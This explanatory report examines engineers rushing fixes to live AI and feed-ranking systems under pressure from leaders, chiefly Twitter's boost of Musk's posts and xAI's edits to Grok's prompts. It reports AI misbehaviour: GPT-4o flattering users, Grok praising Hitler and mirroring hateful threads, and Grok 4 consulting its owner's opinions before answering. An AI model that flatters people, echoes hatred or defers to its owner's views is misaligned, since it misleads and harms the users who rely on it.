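# Overcorrection when engineers patch a deployed AI system under pressure from a leader

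## What counts as an overcorrection, and how is a running system changed?

Companies and governments run chatbots, social-media feeds and other machine-learning systems that millions of people use at once, and their engineers keep changing these systems while they are live. Some urgent changes begin with a complaint from somebody powerful. Suppose the chief executive of a firm that makes headphones and chargers tries the firm's shopping assistant one morning and it recommends a rival's headphones. The complaint reaches the engineers within minutes, and by noon they have given the assistant an instruction never to mention other brands. The chief executive tries again, sees only the firm's own headphones, and is satisfied. That evening a customer asks whether a charger fits another maker's phone, and the new instruction stops the assistant from answering.

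These engineers overcorrected. An overcorrection is a change that removes the fault someone complained about but goes too far or causes a worse fault. If the rival's headphones had still come up, the patch would have been a failure, not an overcorrection. The definition doesn't depend on whether the complaint was fair, and an executive can be right about the headphones and still get a bad fix.

In this report, a leader is a person whose displeasure engineers cannot easily ignore, such as an owner, an executive, a minister or a senator. A hotfix is an urgent change to a running system, made outside the normal release schedule. Many hotfixes are harmless repairs. Many overcorrections also happen without a leader's involvement. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool Claude Code because some users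 were waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. Users then reported that the tool had become less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision after about five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes both changes to feedback from ordinary users.

### The parts engineers can change

The model at the centre of an AI system is a very large set of numbers, adjusted by training on data. Settings, rules, written instructions and ordinary software surround it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces possible causes of harm to the training data, the training method, the written instructions and the software around the model. An engineer with a deadline can therefore change the system in several places, and these differ a good deal in how fast a change takes effect, how many people it reaches and how easily it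 can be undone.

**Ranking weights.** A social-media feed has to decide which posts go on top. In the description that X (2026), the former Twitter, published with its feed's code, a model estimates the probability that a given user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author. The feed then computes

score = Σ (weightᵢ × probability of actionᵢ)

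and sorts the posts by score, after some adjustments such as marking down authors who turn up repeatedly. Likes and reposts have positive weights, blocks and reports negative ones. A ranking multiplier is a further number, by which the feed multiplies a post's score before sorting.

Engineers need a trial on real users to learn how a score multiplier changes a post's audience. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, warned against assuming that doubling a score doubles the audience, after Twitter's code turned out to multiply paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Suppose the top post scores 7. Doubling another post's score from 3 to 6 does not move it to the top, but doubling a score from 4 to 8 does. Users then react to what they see, and their reactions affect later rankings.

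Twitter kept its weights separate from the rest of the code because it changed them so often. Changing a weight can be quick and can affect everyone who opens the feed, and restoring the old value is no harder. But the likes and follows people gave in the meantime remain, and a model that learns from past engagement will presumably keep using them.

**Filters and blocklists.** A filter removes a post from the feed, rather than moving it up or down as a weight does. X's feed removes posts from blocked authors and posts with muted words before scoring, and removes spam and gore afterward. A blocklist is the list of words, accounts or topics that a filter acts on. Changes to rules like these can spread quickly. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a new security rule reaches 90 percent of the servers in the company's network, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors,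 within seconds. Deleting a bad rule can be just as fast, but noticing that it is bad may take much longer, since users rarely see what a filter has wrongly removed.

The **system prompt** is the operator's standing instructions, which a chatbot reads before every conversation and which take precedence over what the user types. The shopping assistant's line about other brands was a system prompt edit. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that developers can change a prompt instantly by editing text, without new code or retraining. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, revised the prompt of its Grok chatbot several times in one week of July 2025. An edit can reach every conversation in the operator's own app, but it may miss outside programmers who connect to the model directly because, as Ezell and colleagues note, that route may carry no system prompt.

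Removing a line from a prompt is easy once somebody suspects that it is causing a problem. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt that capped the length of the model's messages. The company withdrew it four days later, after one test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. Its engineers found that the instruction was the cause by ablation, which means removing one part of a system, such as one line of a prompt, to measure what that part does.

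**The surrounding code.** Ordinary software assembles the text that the model reads, passes on what it writes and connects it to tools such as a web browser. Companies usually release new code more slowly than a new setting because they have built more checks around it. A code change affects only the users who run the altered part. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful, but only in those resumed sessions. The bug had passed several human and automated reviews. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

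**Further training** changes the numbers inside the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps: the model first learns from examples of ideal responses, then writes its own, which the company's systems rate, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. This used to be slow. OpenAI, for example, released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year. It can now be faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the programming-tool company Cursor retrains a model on its users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

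Further training is also the hardest of these changes to undo selectively. Engineers cannot delete one learned behavior from a model the way they can delete a line from a prompt. In practice, they either restore an earlier version, losing the update's other improvements, or train the model again.

The operator can also **replace the whole model** under the same product name, either with a retrained version or with a new generation. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday, April 27, engineers edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. A company can restore an old model only if it still has the model and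 the machines to run it.

The fast ways to change a running system have tended to be the ones with the fewest checks. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were rushing out protection against a newly discovered security hole. They released the main change gradually. According to Cloudflare, they then switched off an internal testing tool that was getting in the way, using a system that reaches every server within seconds. This second change caused a failure that affected 28 percent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had moved most of its internal settings changes to gradual release.

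### The usual safeguards

A regression is something that worked before a change and works worse after it. The refusal to discuss the other maker's phone was a regression. To catch regressions, engineers run an evaluation suite, a fixed set of tests, on a model before releasing a change. A suite catches only the problems it tests for. OpenAI's suite covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality but had no release test for flattery, and the flattering model passed.

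Staged rollout means releasing a change to a small share of users first and widening it only if nothing goes wrong. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook for engineers, gives an example in which a faulty release makes 20 percent of the requests it handles fail. Because it receives only 5 percent of traffic, only 1 percent of all requests fail. Many teams add a soak period, a set time during which the change runs at limited scale before they widen it. Google's example monitors error codes and slow responses, which suits a web service. But a chatbot can insult a user without responding slowly or returning an error code, so a person or program also has to check what the chatbot says.

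A rollback returns a system to an earlier version. Engineers at Google Cloud hold that a rollout is good only if a rollback is ready. Without one, the team has to find the defect, write a repair and release it while users live with the fault.

These safeguards take time, from minutes for a small test to weeks for a thorough one. A leader who wants the problem gone by tonight is knowingly or unknowingly asking engineers to skip some of them.

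### The sequence to look for

In outline, an overcorrection under pressure runs like this:

1. A leader complains about something the system did.
2. Engineers get a deadline, stated or understood.
3. They write a fix and judge it only by whether the complaint goes away.
4. They release it to everyone.
5. A side effect appears somewhere nobody had checked.
6. They reverse part of the change, usually the part that caused the embarrassment, and leave the rest.

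The third step causes most of the harm. The chief executive tested the fix only by asking about headphones again, and it worked perfectly. A dozen ordinary customer questions would have exposed the overcorrection.

Outsiders seldom see all six steps in a real case. They can see a public complaint, a side effect and often a reversal, but they rarely learn about the deadline or what the engineers tested unless an insider talks. The second half of the list, a harmful release followed by a hasty reversal, is not evidence of pressure from a leader. OpenAI's flattering model and Anthropic's cap on message length were both released to the public, did harm and were withdrawn, but neither company's account mentions a leader's complaint.

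### How good is the evidence that a leader was behind it?

Evidence that a leader was behind a change varies in strength. The strongest is a report from someone in a position to know that the leader told engineers to make the change, as journalists' sources said happened at Twitter in February 2023. A public complaint followed by a change is weaker evidence, as with Grok in 2025, after Musk had objected to its answers. In that case the order of events is clear, but the link between them is still a guess, because the engineers may have planned the change anyway.

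The weakest grade of evidence is inference from timing or motive. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes one such case. President Trump launched a chatbot on the website America.gov on September 29, 2026. Asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it answered that federal assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome, and Trump's opponents shared its election answers. A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The motive is obvious and the timing is suggestive. But no order has come to light, and the chatbot was still contradicting Trump's claim about record inflation that same day. The reporting doesn't establish whether the change was a narrow, hurried patch, staff acting on their own initiative, or a rule about elections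 unrelated to the president's feelings.

Most accounts of such incidents come from journalists' sources or from the company itself. Ezell and colleagues observe that public records of AI incidents rest largely on public information and leave out the sensitive material that would identify causes. Anonymous insiders may have seen only part of what happened, or may hold a grudge. Companies know exactly what changed and when, and can describe it very well, but they have strong reasons to say less about who asked for the change.

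In February 2025, for instance, users found a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed a new employee and said that Musk "was not involved at any point". The company is the only source for this account. It may well be true, but it would not rule out pressure, because an employee can act on a guess about what the owner wants without being told to.

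Outsiders can sometimes check a company's account against its published records. When xAI blamed a passage in Grok's prompt for antisemitic posts in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the passage did not appear in the prompt history the company had published. Later accounts can also introduce errors. Neumann and colleagues, for example, attribute the July posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for a different incident in May.

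## What happened when Twitter's engineers were told to raise Elon Musk's reach?

The best documented overcorrection under pressure happened at Twitter in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company and became its chief executive. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the technology newsletter Platformer, whose reporters Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton interviewed employees and obtained internal documents.

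Musk had been worrying about the size of his audience for weeks. On Tuesday, February 7, he called engineers and advisers together and demanded an explanation. According to Platformer's *Elon Musk fires a top Twitter engineer over his declining view count*, one of the company's two remaining principal engineers suggested that the public was losing interest in him. Employees showed Musk a Google Trends chart on which his search popularity had fallen from a peak of 100 the previous April to 9. Engineers had already checked whether the ranking system was limiting his account's reach and found no evidence that it was. Musk fired the principal engineer on the spot. Another employee told Platformer that when Musk asked a question, people looked for "the least fireable response".

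### From the Super Bowl to Tuesday

On Sunday, February 12, Musk and President Biden both posted support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views. Musk's got a little more than 9.1 million, although he had about 129 million followers. Biden had 29.5 million, according to *Elon Musk reportedly ordered Twitter engineers to boost his tweets* (Gordon, 2023). The comparison was slightly unfair to Musk because he deleted his post after the Eagles lost, which stopped its count, while Biden's could go on gathering views.

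Musk flew from the game in Phoenix to the San Francisco Bay Area that night. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, published two days later, describes what followed. Musk's deputies had told the engineers that weekend that they would all lose their jobs unless they fixed the problem with his engagement. Late on Sunday night, Musk addressed the team in person. At 2:36 on Monday morning, his cousin James Musk messaged everyone online in the company's chat system. He wrote, "We are debugging an issue with engagement across the platform," and asked for help from anyone who could write software. The engineers who logged on learned that the issue was the Super Bowl post.

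About 80 people eventually joined the project, working through the night on possible causes and fixes. One theory was that the system was showing Musk less because so many users had blocked or muted him in recent months. There were also signs of a technical fault. Twitter's feed normally promotes accounts whose posts do well, but by some internal estimates Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have. So his complaint may have had some basis, despite what the engineers had found the week before.

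By Monday afternoon the engineers had released a fix that overrode the ranking, so it did not depend on knowing the cause. Musk sent some of that day's posts during calls with the engineers to test whether the fix was working as well as he wanted.

The change raised Musk's reach far too much. People who opened the app on Monday found a dozen or more of his posts and replies in their feeds, including millions of people who did not follow him. By one internal estimate, more than 90 percent of his followers were now seeing his posts. After an uproar, Musk asked users to "stay tuned while we make adjustments" to the algorithm. On Tuesday afternoon he posted a picture of a woman labeled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding a bottle of milk to a woman labeled "Twitter". The post reached 118.4 million views, while some of his posts earlier in the month had drawn fewer than 8 million. By then the engineers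 had reduced the boost but not removed it.

The users' reaction may have made the original problem worse. If blocks and mutes were holding down Musk's reach, the engineers had given people a reason to add more of them. On Wednesday #BlockElon became the top trending hashtag on Twitter. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, found that its use had risen more than tenfold, and that many people stopped sharing Musk's posts after using it.

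### What the engineers changed

Twitter described the workings of its feed in a post of March 31, 2023. For each user, the system scored and sorted about 1,500 candidate posts, then applied further rules and filters to keep the feed balanced and varied. According to Platformer, the fix gave Musk's account special treatment in three places:

- The new code automatically "greenlit" all of his posts, which let them past the filters that were supposed to select the best content.
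- It applied a ranking multiplier of 1,000 to them. Employees called this a "power user multiplier", although Musk was the only user who had it.
- It exempted him from the rules that stop a single account from flooding the feed.

Platformer calls the boost both a factor of 1,000 and "a constant score", so it is unclear whether the engineers multiplied Musk's score by 1,000 or replaced it with a fixed high number. Either would put him above everyone else.

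For comparison, Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by four at most, so Musk's multiplier was 250 times the largest of theirs.

To illustrate the effect, suppose one user's screen has room for three of five candidate posts, and the flooding rule limits each author to one post per screen.

| Post | Ordinary score | Score with the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| A sister's wedding photo | 9 | 9 |
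| A storm warning from the local paper | 7 | 7 |
| Musk on rockets | 4 | 4,000 |
| A joke from Musk | 2 | 2,000 |
| Musk's one-word reply to a stranger | 0.1 | 100 |

Before the fix, the user sees the photo, the storm warning and Musk's post on rockets, in that order. If the engineers add the multiplier but keep the flooding rule, Musk's post moves to the top, followed by the photo and the warning. That is annoying, but the user still learns about the storm. If they also remove the flooding rule, Musk's three posts fill the screen and push the warning off it.

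The one-word reply had an ordinary score of 0.1 because the model predicted that this user would have almost no interest in it. To beat it now, another post would have to score more than 100, about eleven times as much as the wedding photo. The model's predictions still decide which of Musk's posts comes first, but they no longer have any say between Musk and anyone else. (If the boost really was a constant score, they didn't even settle the order among his own posts.)

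The example assumes a strict limit of one post per author, but the real rule may have been softer. Code that the company released later lowers the scores of an author's repeat posts instead of excluding them. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* reports that the second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third 43.75 percent. These reductions are far too small to offset a factor of 1,000. Even at the third post's rate, the one-word reply would drop from 100 to about 44 and still rank well above the wedding photo. If the rule already worked this way in February 2023, the multiplier would have flooded the feed even with the rule in place.

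### Why "half as often" did not call for a large multiplier

Some engineers thought that Musk's posts were appearing about half as often as they should. But doubling a post's score need not double its audience, as Narayanan warned in his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A score only affects the order of posts on one user's screen, while appearances are counted across millions of screens. We therefore cannot conclude from the engineers' estimate that multiplying his scores by 1,000 was 500 times too much.

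Suppose that a post from Musk appears for 20 out of every 100 users and the engineers think it should appear for 40. The multiplier they need depends on how far the post's score falls short for the next 20 users. If it scores 4 for each of them and the last post that fits on the screen scores 4.2, raising Musk's scores by 6 percent is enough to double his appearances. If the last post that fits scores 12, his scores have to more than triple. The estimate of "half as often" is the same in both cases, so the engineers can find the right multiplier only by running a trial. They can skip the trial if they use a factor of 1,000, because that puts the post in front of nearly all 100 users whatever the gaps between scores.

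There is also a good case for using no multiplier at all. If the system was failing to deliver some posts, or was counting blocks too heavily, the engineers could have fixed that fault, which would also have helped other large accounts with the same problem. Twitter was doing some similar work around then. In its March description, it said it had recently stopped using a 12-year-old service that supplied posts from the accounts a user follows.

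### Is Platformer's account true?

On Friday, February 17, Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee who, he said, had been on paid leave for months and had already accepted a job at Google. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*, reported his denial and the response of Schiffer and Newton, who called Musk's claim "completely false" and stood by their story. Musk also said that a review of his likes and views over six months, especially relative to his number of followers, showed no boost above normal levels. According to him, there had only been a bug that briefly gave replies the same prominence as ordinary posts.

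The six-month review is weak evidence. If Musk's audience had shrunk over the winter, as he believed, a boost could have restored it to its old size, which would look normal by this measure.

Timothy Graham, a bot researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, collected the view counts of Musk's posts through the data connection that Twitter then offered to outside programmers. Nickels (2023) reports in *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* that Musk's views rose by 737 percent in the hours when the change was supposed to have happened, and that his daily total nearly tripled. A 737 percent rise means a little over eight times as many views, far less than the 1,000-fold increase in score, which again shows that score and reach are only loosely connected.

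Graham's data fit Platformer's story, but their main limit is that they don't show what caused the jump in views. Musk's daily total also rises when he posts more. According to gHacks' *Did Elon Musk hack Twitter's algorithm to become the most followed user?*, his total had already passed 300 million on occasional days before the change, probably for that reason, though it passed 600 million afterward. The counts also came from Twitter, and Platformer warned that there were good reasons to doubt them.

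Gravino and colleagues added a comparison with Biden. They collected everything that he and Musk posted from February 1 to 21 and used the first week as a baseline. Musk's views were abnormally high from February 13 to 16, peaking at about four standard deviations above the baseline, while Biden's showed no such rise. The chance that a viewer would like one of Musk's posts stayed the same, so better posts probably don't explain the increase. The dates also match those Platformer reported.

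This is good evidence that something lifted Musk's posts, but it does not rule out his bug. Of the 526 posts by Musk in the dataset, 419 were replies. Biden posted 250 times, and only 12 of those were replies. A bug that made everyone's replies more prominent would therefore have sent Musk's numbers up and left Biden's almost untouched. (The researchers also link the boost to a burst of Google searches for Musk that lasted a few minutes. Their chart places the burst in the early hours of February 13, before the fix that Platformer dates to Monday afternoon, so it probably had another cause.)

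The testimony of several insiders, the documents, and the timing all count against the bug as the whole explanation. It would be quite a coincidence if an unrelated bug had spread Musk's posts everywhere within a day of engineers working all night to spread them. The bug could also have come from that work, in which case Musk's version also describes an overcorrection, though an accidental one. The order to raise his reach is well supported, but the exact figure of 1,000 is less certain because it comes only from Platformer's sources.

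### What the published code can settle

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published part of the code behind its feed, and readers quickly found a label in it called "author_is_elon", next to labels for Democrats, Republicans and power users. *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm* (Capelouto, 2023) reported that Haofei Wang, a senior engineering manager, confirmed the label in a live broadcast that day and said it was "only for stats tracking purposes". Musk said he had not known about it. Twitter soon deleted the code that collected these statistics. Anil Dash, the head of the software company Glitch, told Fortune (2023) that the labels probably had a pretty boring explanation.

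In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) found that Twitter fed statistics on Musk's account into its system for running experiments, which the company had at least historically used to decide whether to release a change. Engineers could see how a change affected Musk's numbers in a trial before they released it to everyone. Messing considered this consistent with the reports of a boost, since engineers who had built one would want to measure it. It isn't proof, because a company can count an account's views without raising them.

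The label for power users slightly supports Platformer's account, because Platformer had reported the internal name "power user multiplier" in February, six weeks before the code came out. A few days before the release, Platformer's *The secret list of Twitter VIPs getting boosted over everyone else* added that an engineer had drawn up a list of prominent accounts in December, after Musk asked whether the ranking system was suppressing his posts. The list had about 35 names, including Biden's. At first the engineers only monitored these accounts. Later they exempted them from the flooding rule as well, but did not give them Musk's boost.

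Neither Messing nor Capelouto reports a multiplier for Musk in the published code. This is weak evidence about February, since Twitter had six weeks to remove one and stored its ranking weights separately. Employees had told Platformer to expect a partial release. Later releases are no more useful, because engineers have since rebuilt the system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) also note in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. Settling the matter would require the settings that were live on February 13, 2023, which the company has not released.

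## What happened to Grok after Musk complained about its answers?

Twitter's engineers told reporters about the order to raise Musk's reach, but the company never released the settings they changed. Outsiders can often read the edits to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI, word for word, because xAI has published many of Grok's instructions since May 2025. The evidence linking those edits to Musk comes mostly from his own posts on X.

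Anyone on X can type "@grok" in a post to get a short public reply from Grok, and users can also talk to the chatbot in a private tab. The public bot has its own system prompt. Most of the trouble in 2025 involved the public bot.

### Two edits that xAI blamed on employees

xAI released a new model, Grok 3, in February 2025. Within days, users were sharing screenshots in which it said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, the company's chief engineer, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it. Two days later, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, came another patch, this time against answers that accused the two men of spreading misinformation.

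The second patch was the instruction to ignore such sources. Users found it by asking Grok to show the reasoning behind an answer. xAI blamed a new employee, not Musk. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported Babuschkin's explanation that the employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

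The only evidence of a leader's influence here is motive. But the company had just rushed to fix an embarrassing answer about its owner, so an employee may well have concluded that it would welcome a similar fix.

Removing the line did not fully restore the old answers. In April, Grok still wasn't repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that the company might be using other methods, such as further training. If so, the published prompts may not fully explain what happened in July.

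At about 3:15 in the morning on May 14, somebody edited the public bot's prompt so that it would give what xAI called "a specific response on a political topic" (quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'*, 2025). For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song. Grok also raised the subject with a user who had posted a video of a cat drinking water. When people complained, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject.

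Whoever wrote the line presumably wanted Grok to answer questions about South Africa in a particular way. But the wording doesn't seem to have limited the line to that subject, so it also affected replies about baseball.

The next day Grok said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, claiming that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes. The Decoder suspected this was a side effect of the same edit, which had reportedly instructed Grok to distrust mainstream narratives in general. The evidence for that wording is poor because it comes from a screenshot in which Grok described its own prompt, and chatbots often get such descriptions wrong.

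Musk grew up in South Africa and has argued that a white genocide is happening there, a claim that experts and a South African court reject. This again suggests a motive for the edit, but none of these reports mentions a complaint from him about Grok's answers on the subject. xAI called the edit unauthorized and did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish its prompts and require a review of every change.

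### The complaint about "legacy media"

The evidence is better from June onward because Musk complained in public. Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

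Musk also had a larger plan to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train it on the result. On June 21 he asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that their replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Covid vaccines had killed millions of people.

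On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that people would notice a difference. On Sunday evening the company added several lines to Grok's published prompt. One told Grok to presume that opinions from the media were biased, and another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them well.

The complaint, promise, announcement and edit all came within about three weeks, and the edit closely matched the complaint. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the complaint led to the edit, but it doesn't show whether Musk chose the wording, saw it beforehand or set a deadline. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, considered it unclear whether he was driving the changes at all. Given his announcement, it would be surprising if he had nothing to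 do with them.

### The praise of Hitler on July 8

The exact times matter for what follows, so they are all in Pacific time here.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday, July 5 | Grok tells a user that Jewish executives influence the "progressive" content of Hollywood films |
| Sunday, July 6, 4:01 PM | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the published prompt |
| Monday, July 7, about 11 PM | Engineers update code that feeds the public bot |
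| Tuesday, July 8 | Grok praises Hitler in public replies |
| Tuesday, July 8, 3:13 PM | xAI disables the public bot |
| Tuesday night | News reports say the "politically incorrect" line has gone |

On Tuesday, X users were arguing about a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had mocked the children who died when floods hit a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok replied with a claim that surnames like Steinberg kept turning up among anti-white activists, and added a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

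Far-right accounts noticed and began goading the bot. It called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and wrote violent rape stories at users' request. CBS News found that Grok wrote several times that it had identified the wrong woman as Steinberg, then went on making antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes later in the same conversation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports that observers also saw some antisemitic comments in threads without clear prompting.

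After xAI stopped the text replies, the bot answered with images for a while and then not at all. Users could still talk to Grok in the private tab, as Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. Turkey blocked some of the bot's content because it had insulted President Erdogan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

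### Old instructions or new ones?

On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. He did not say in either remark which part of the prompt had gone wrong.

xAI (2025) gave a fuller explanation on July 12. According to the company, the model itself was fine, and the fault was in the code that prepares what the public bot reads. Monday night's update had attached a list of old instructions that engineers had already retired. Using ablation, the company found three lines responsible:

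- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should "reply to the post just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI said these lines together made Grok copy the attitudes in a thread, including hatred, when it should have refused to do so. The old instructions were active for 16 hours.

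Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* argued that the lines xAI had published on Sunday had probably contributed to Grok's behavior, and NPR also traced the behavior to the weekend's edit. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

The timing supports xAI's account. The "politically incorrect" line had been in the prompt for about 31 hours when the code changed, and the reported praise of Hitler dates from Tuesday, after the change. This is only moderate evidence, because something also had to provoke the outburst. If the argument over Steinberg had started on Monday, the published line might have been enough to cause it.

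xAI's explanation also fits how the bot behaved. A bot that copies the thread it is in will go on making antisemitic remarks after admitting a mistake, because the earlier remarks are still there for it to read. Grok certainly can pick up a user's manner. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of its exchanges on X, includes one with a user who had sworn at it while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok gave the scientific explanation in equally foul language.

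Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, a commentary written the day after the outburst, doubted that the "politically incorrect" line alone could have caused it. He was very confident that adding the line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. But he also relayed an observation that supports the critics, which was that Sunday's edit went beyond the two widely quoted lines. It also removed instructions to be cautious about posts on X and search results, and without them trolls would mislead the bot more easily.

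Mowshowitz leaned toward another cause, further training. Retraining a model that both versions shared should have affected both, but the private tab was behaving normally in all the reports he had seen, which is some evidence against his explanation. The private tab doesn't help to choose between xAI and its critics, because Neumann and colleagues place the "politically incorrect" line in the prompt of X's "Ask Grok" function. That line could also have affected only the public bot.

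Neither explanation accounts for Saturday's replies. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) dates the exchange about Jewish executives to July 5, a day before the published edit and two days before the code update. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had said that claims of "Jewish control" of the media were antisemitic. Mowshowitz also quotes a user who noticed, after Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental", that the published prompt hadn't changed. The most obvious possible cause is whatever Musk announced on July 4, which xAI has not described. But that same Saturday, Grok blamed Musk's cuts to the weather service for deaths in the floods, so it was not reliably partisan. The user's leading question about who "runs Hollywood" may explain much of the answer.

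### Can both explanations be true?

They can, because a chatbot reads all its instructions together. Suppose that xAI replays 1,000 hostile threads with each combination of instructions and counts the replies that praise Hitler. These numbers are invented:

| Instructions in the prompt | Replies praising Hitler |
|---|---|
| Neither the old lines nor Sunday's edit | 0 |
| Sunday's edit only | 1 |
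| The old lines only | 3 |
| Both | 60 |

An engineer who starts with both the old lines and Sunday's edit, then removes the old lines, sees the count fall from 60 to 1 and blames those lines. If a colleague removes Sunday's edit instead, the count falls from 60 to 3, and the colleague blames the edit. Both ablations are sound, but each finds only half of the cause. In its statement, xAI blamed only old lines. If its engineers kept Sunday's edit in place throughout their tests, they could not have learned what it contributed.

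The history slightly supports the idea that Sunday's edit and the old lines caused the outburst together. Sunday's edit ran alone for about 31 hours without any reported praise of Hitler. The old lines had presumably been in use before xAI retired them, also without a known outburst like this one. One of them was an instruction not to blindly defer to mainstream authority or media, which closely resembles a prompt instruction that Quiroz-Gutierrez dates to about two months earlier. This evidence is thin, because the model may have changed since then and Grok's remarks about the Holocaust date from that spring.

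The old lines probably triggered Tuesday's outburst, but xAI's account is probably incomplete. It also does little to show that the outburst was unrelated to Musk's complaint. One of the three lines that xAI's own tests identified as harmful told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and xAI had added a similar instruction two days before the outburst.

To settle the matter, xAI would need to publish the full text that the bot received on July 7 and 8, the results of a test like the one in the table, and a description of what it changed on July 4. Outsiders can't run the test themselves. The public bot ran on Grok 3 at the time, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which compared Grok's political answers across two later tests, reports that nobody can query that model anymore.

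### The edits of July 11 to 15

xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on July 9 and turned the public bot back on that Saturday, July 12. Meanwhile it kept rewriting the prompt. An edit of July 11 asked Grok for more independence and warned it against blind trust in the mainstream media and other secondary sources. The prompt history that Neumann and colleagues quote also shows the deleted permission coming back by July 12 in slightly different words. Grok's response could now "be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated".

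The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found that xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts but included it in Grok 4's. The Decoder's later report on the New York Times test dates the permission's return to July 15. The reports may differ because xAI keeps several prompt files. Either way, the company withdrew the permission for a few days at most.

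Another reason to doubt that the permission alone caused the outburst is that xAI restored it, and none of the reports on these edits describes a second wave of praise for Hitler. The comparison is imperfect because xAI had also changed the model and said it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted it.

Another instruction to Grok from that week was to "never parrot the crap from context", apparently to stop it from copying other people's posts. xAI deleted the instruction on July 15.

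The same day's edits dealt with a new problem, which was that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. When AFP asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up Musk's posts on the subject before replying. The Decoder found that it didn't do this for harmless questions, such as which type of mango is best. The prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. According to the statement that Willison quotes, Grok's reasoning was that it had no opinion of its own as an AI but was built by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said.

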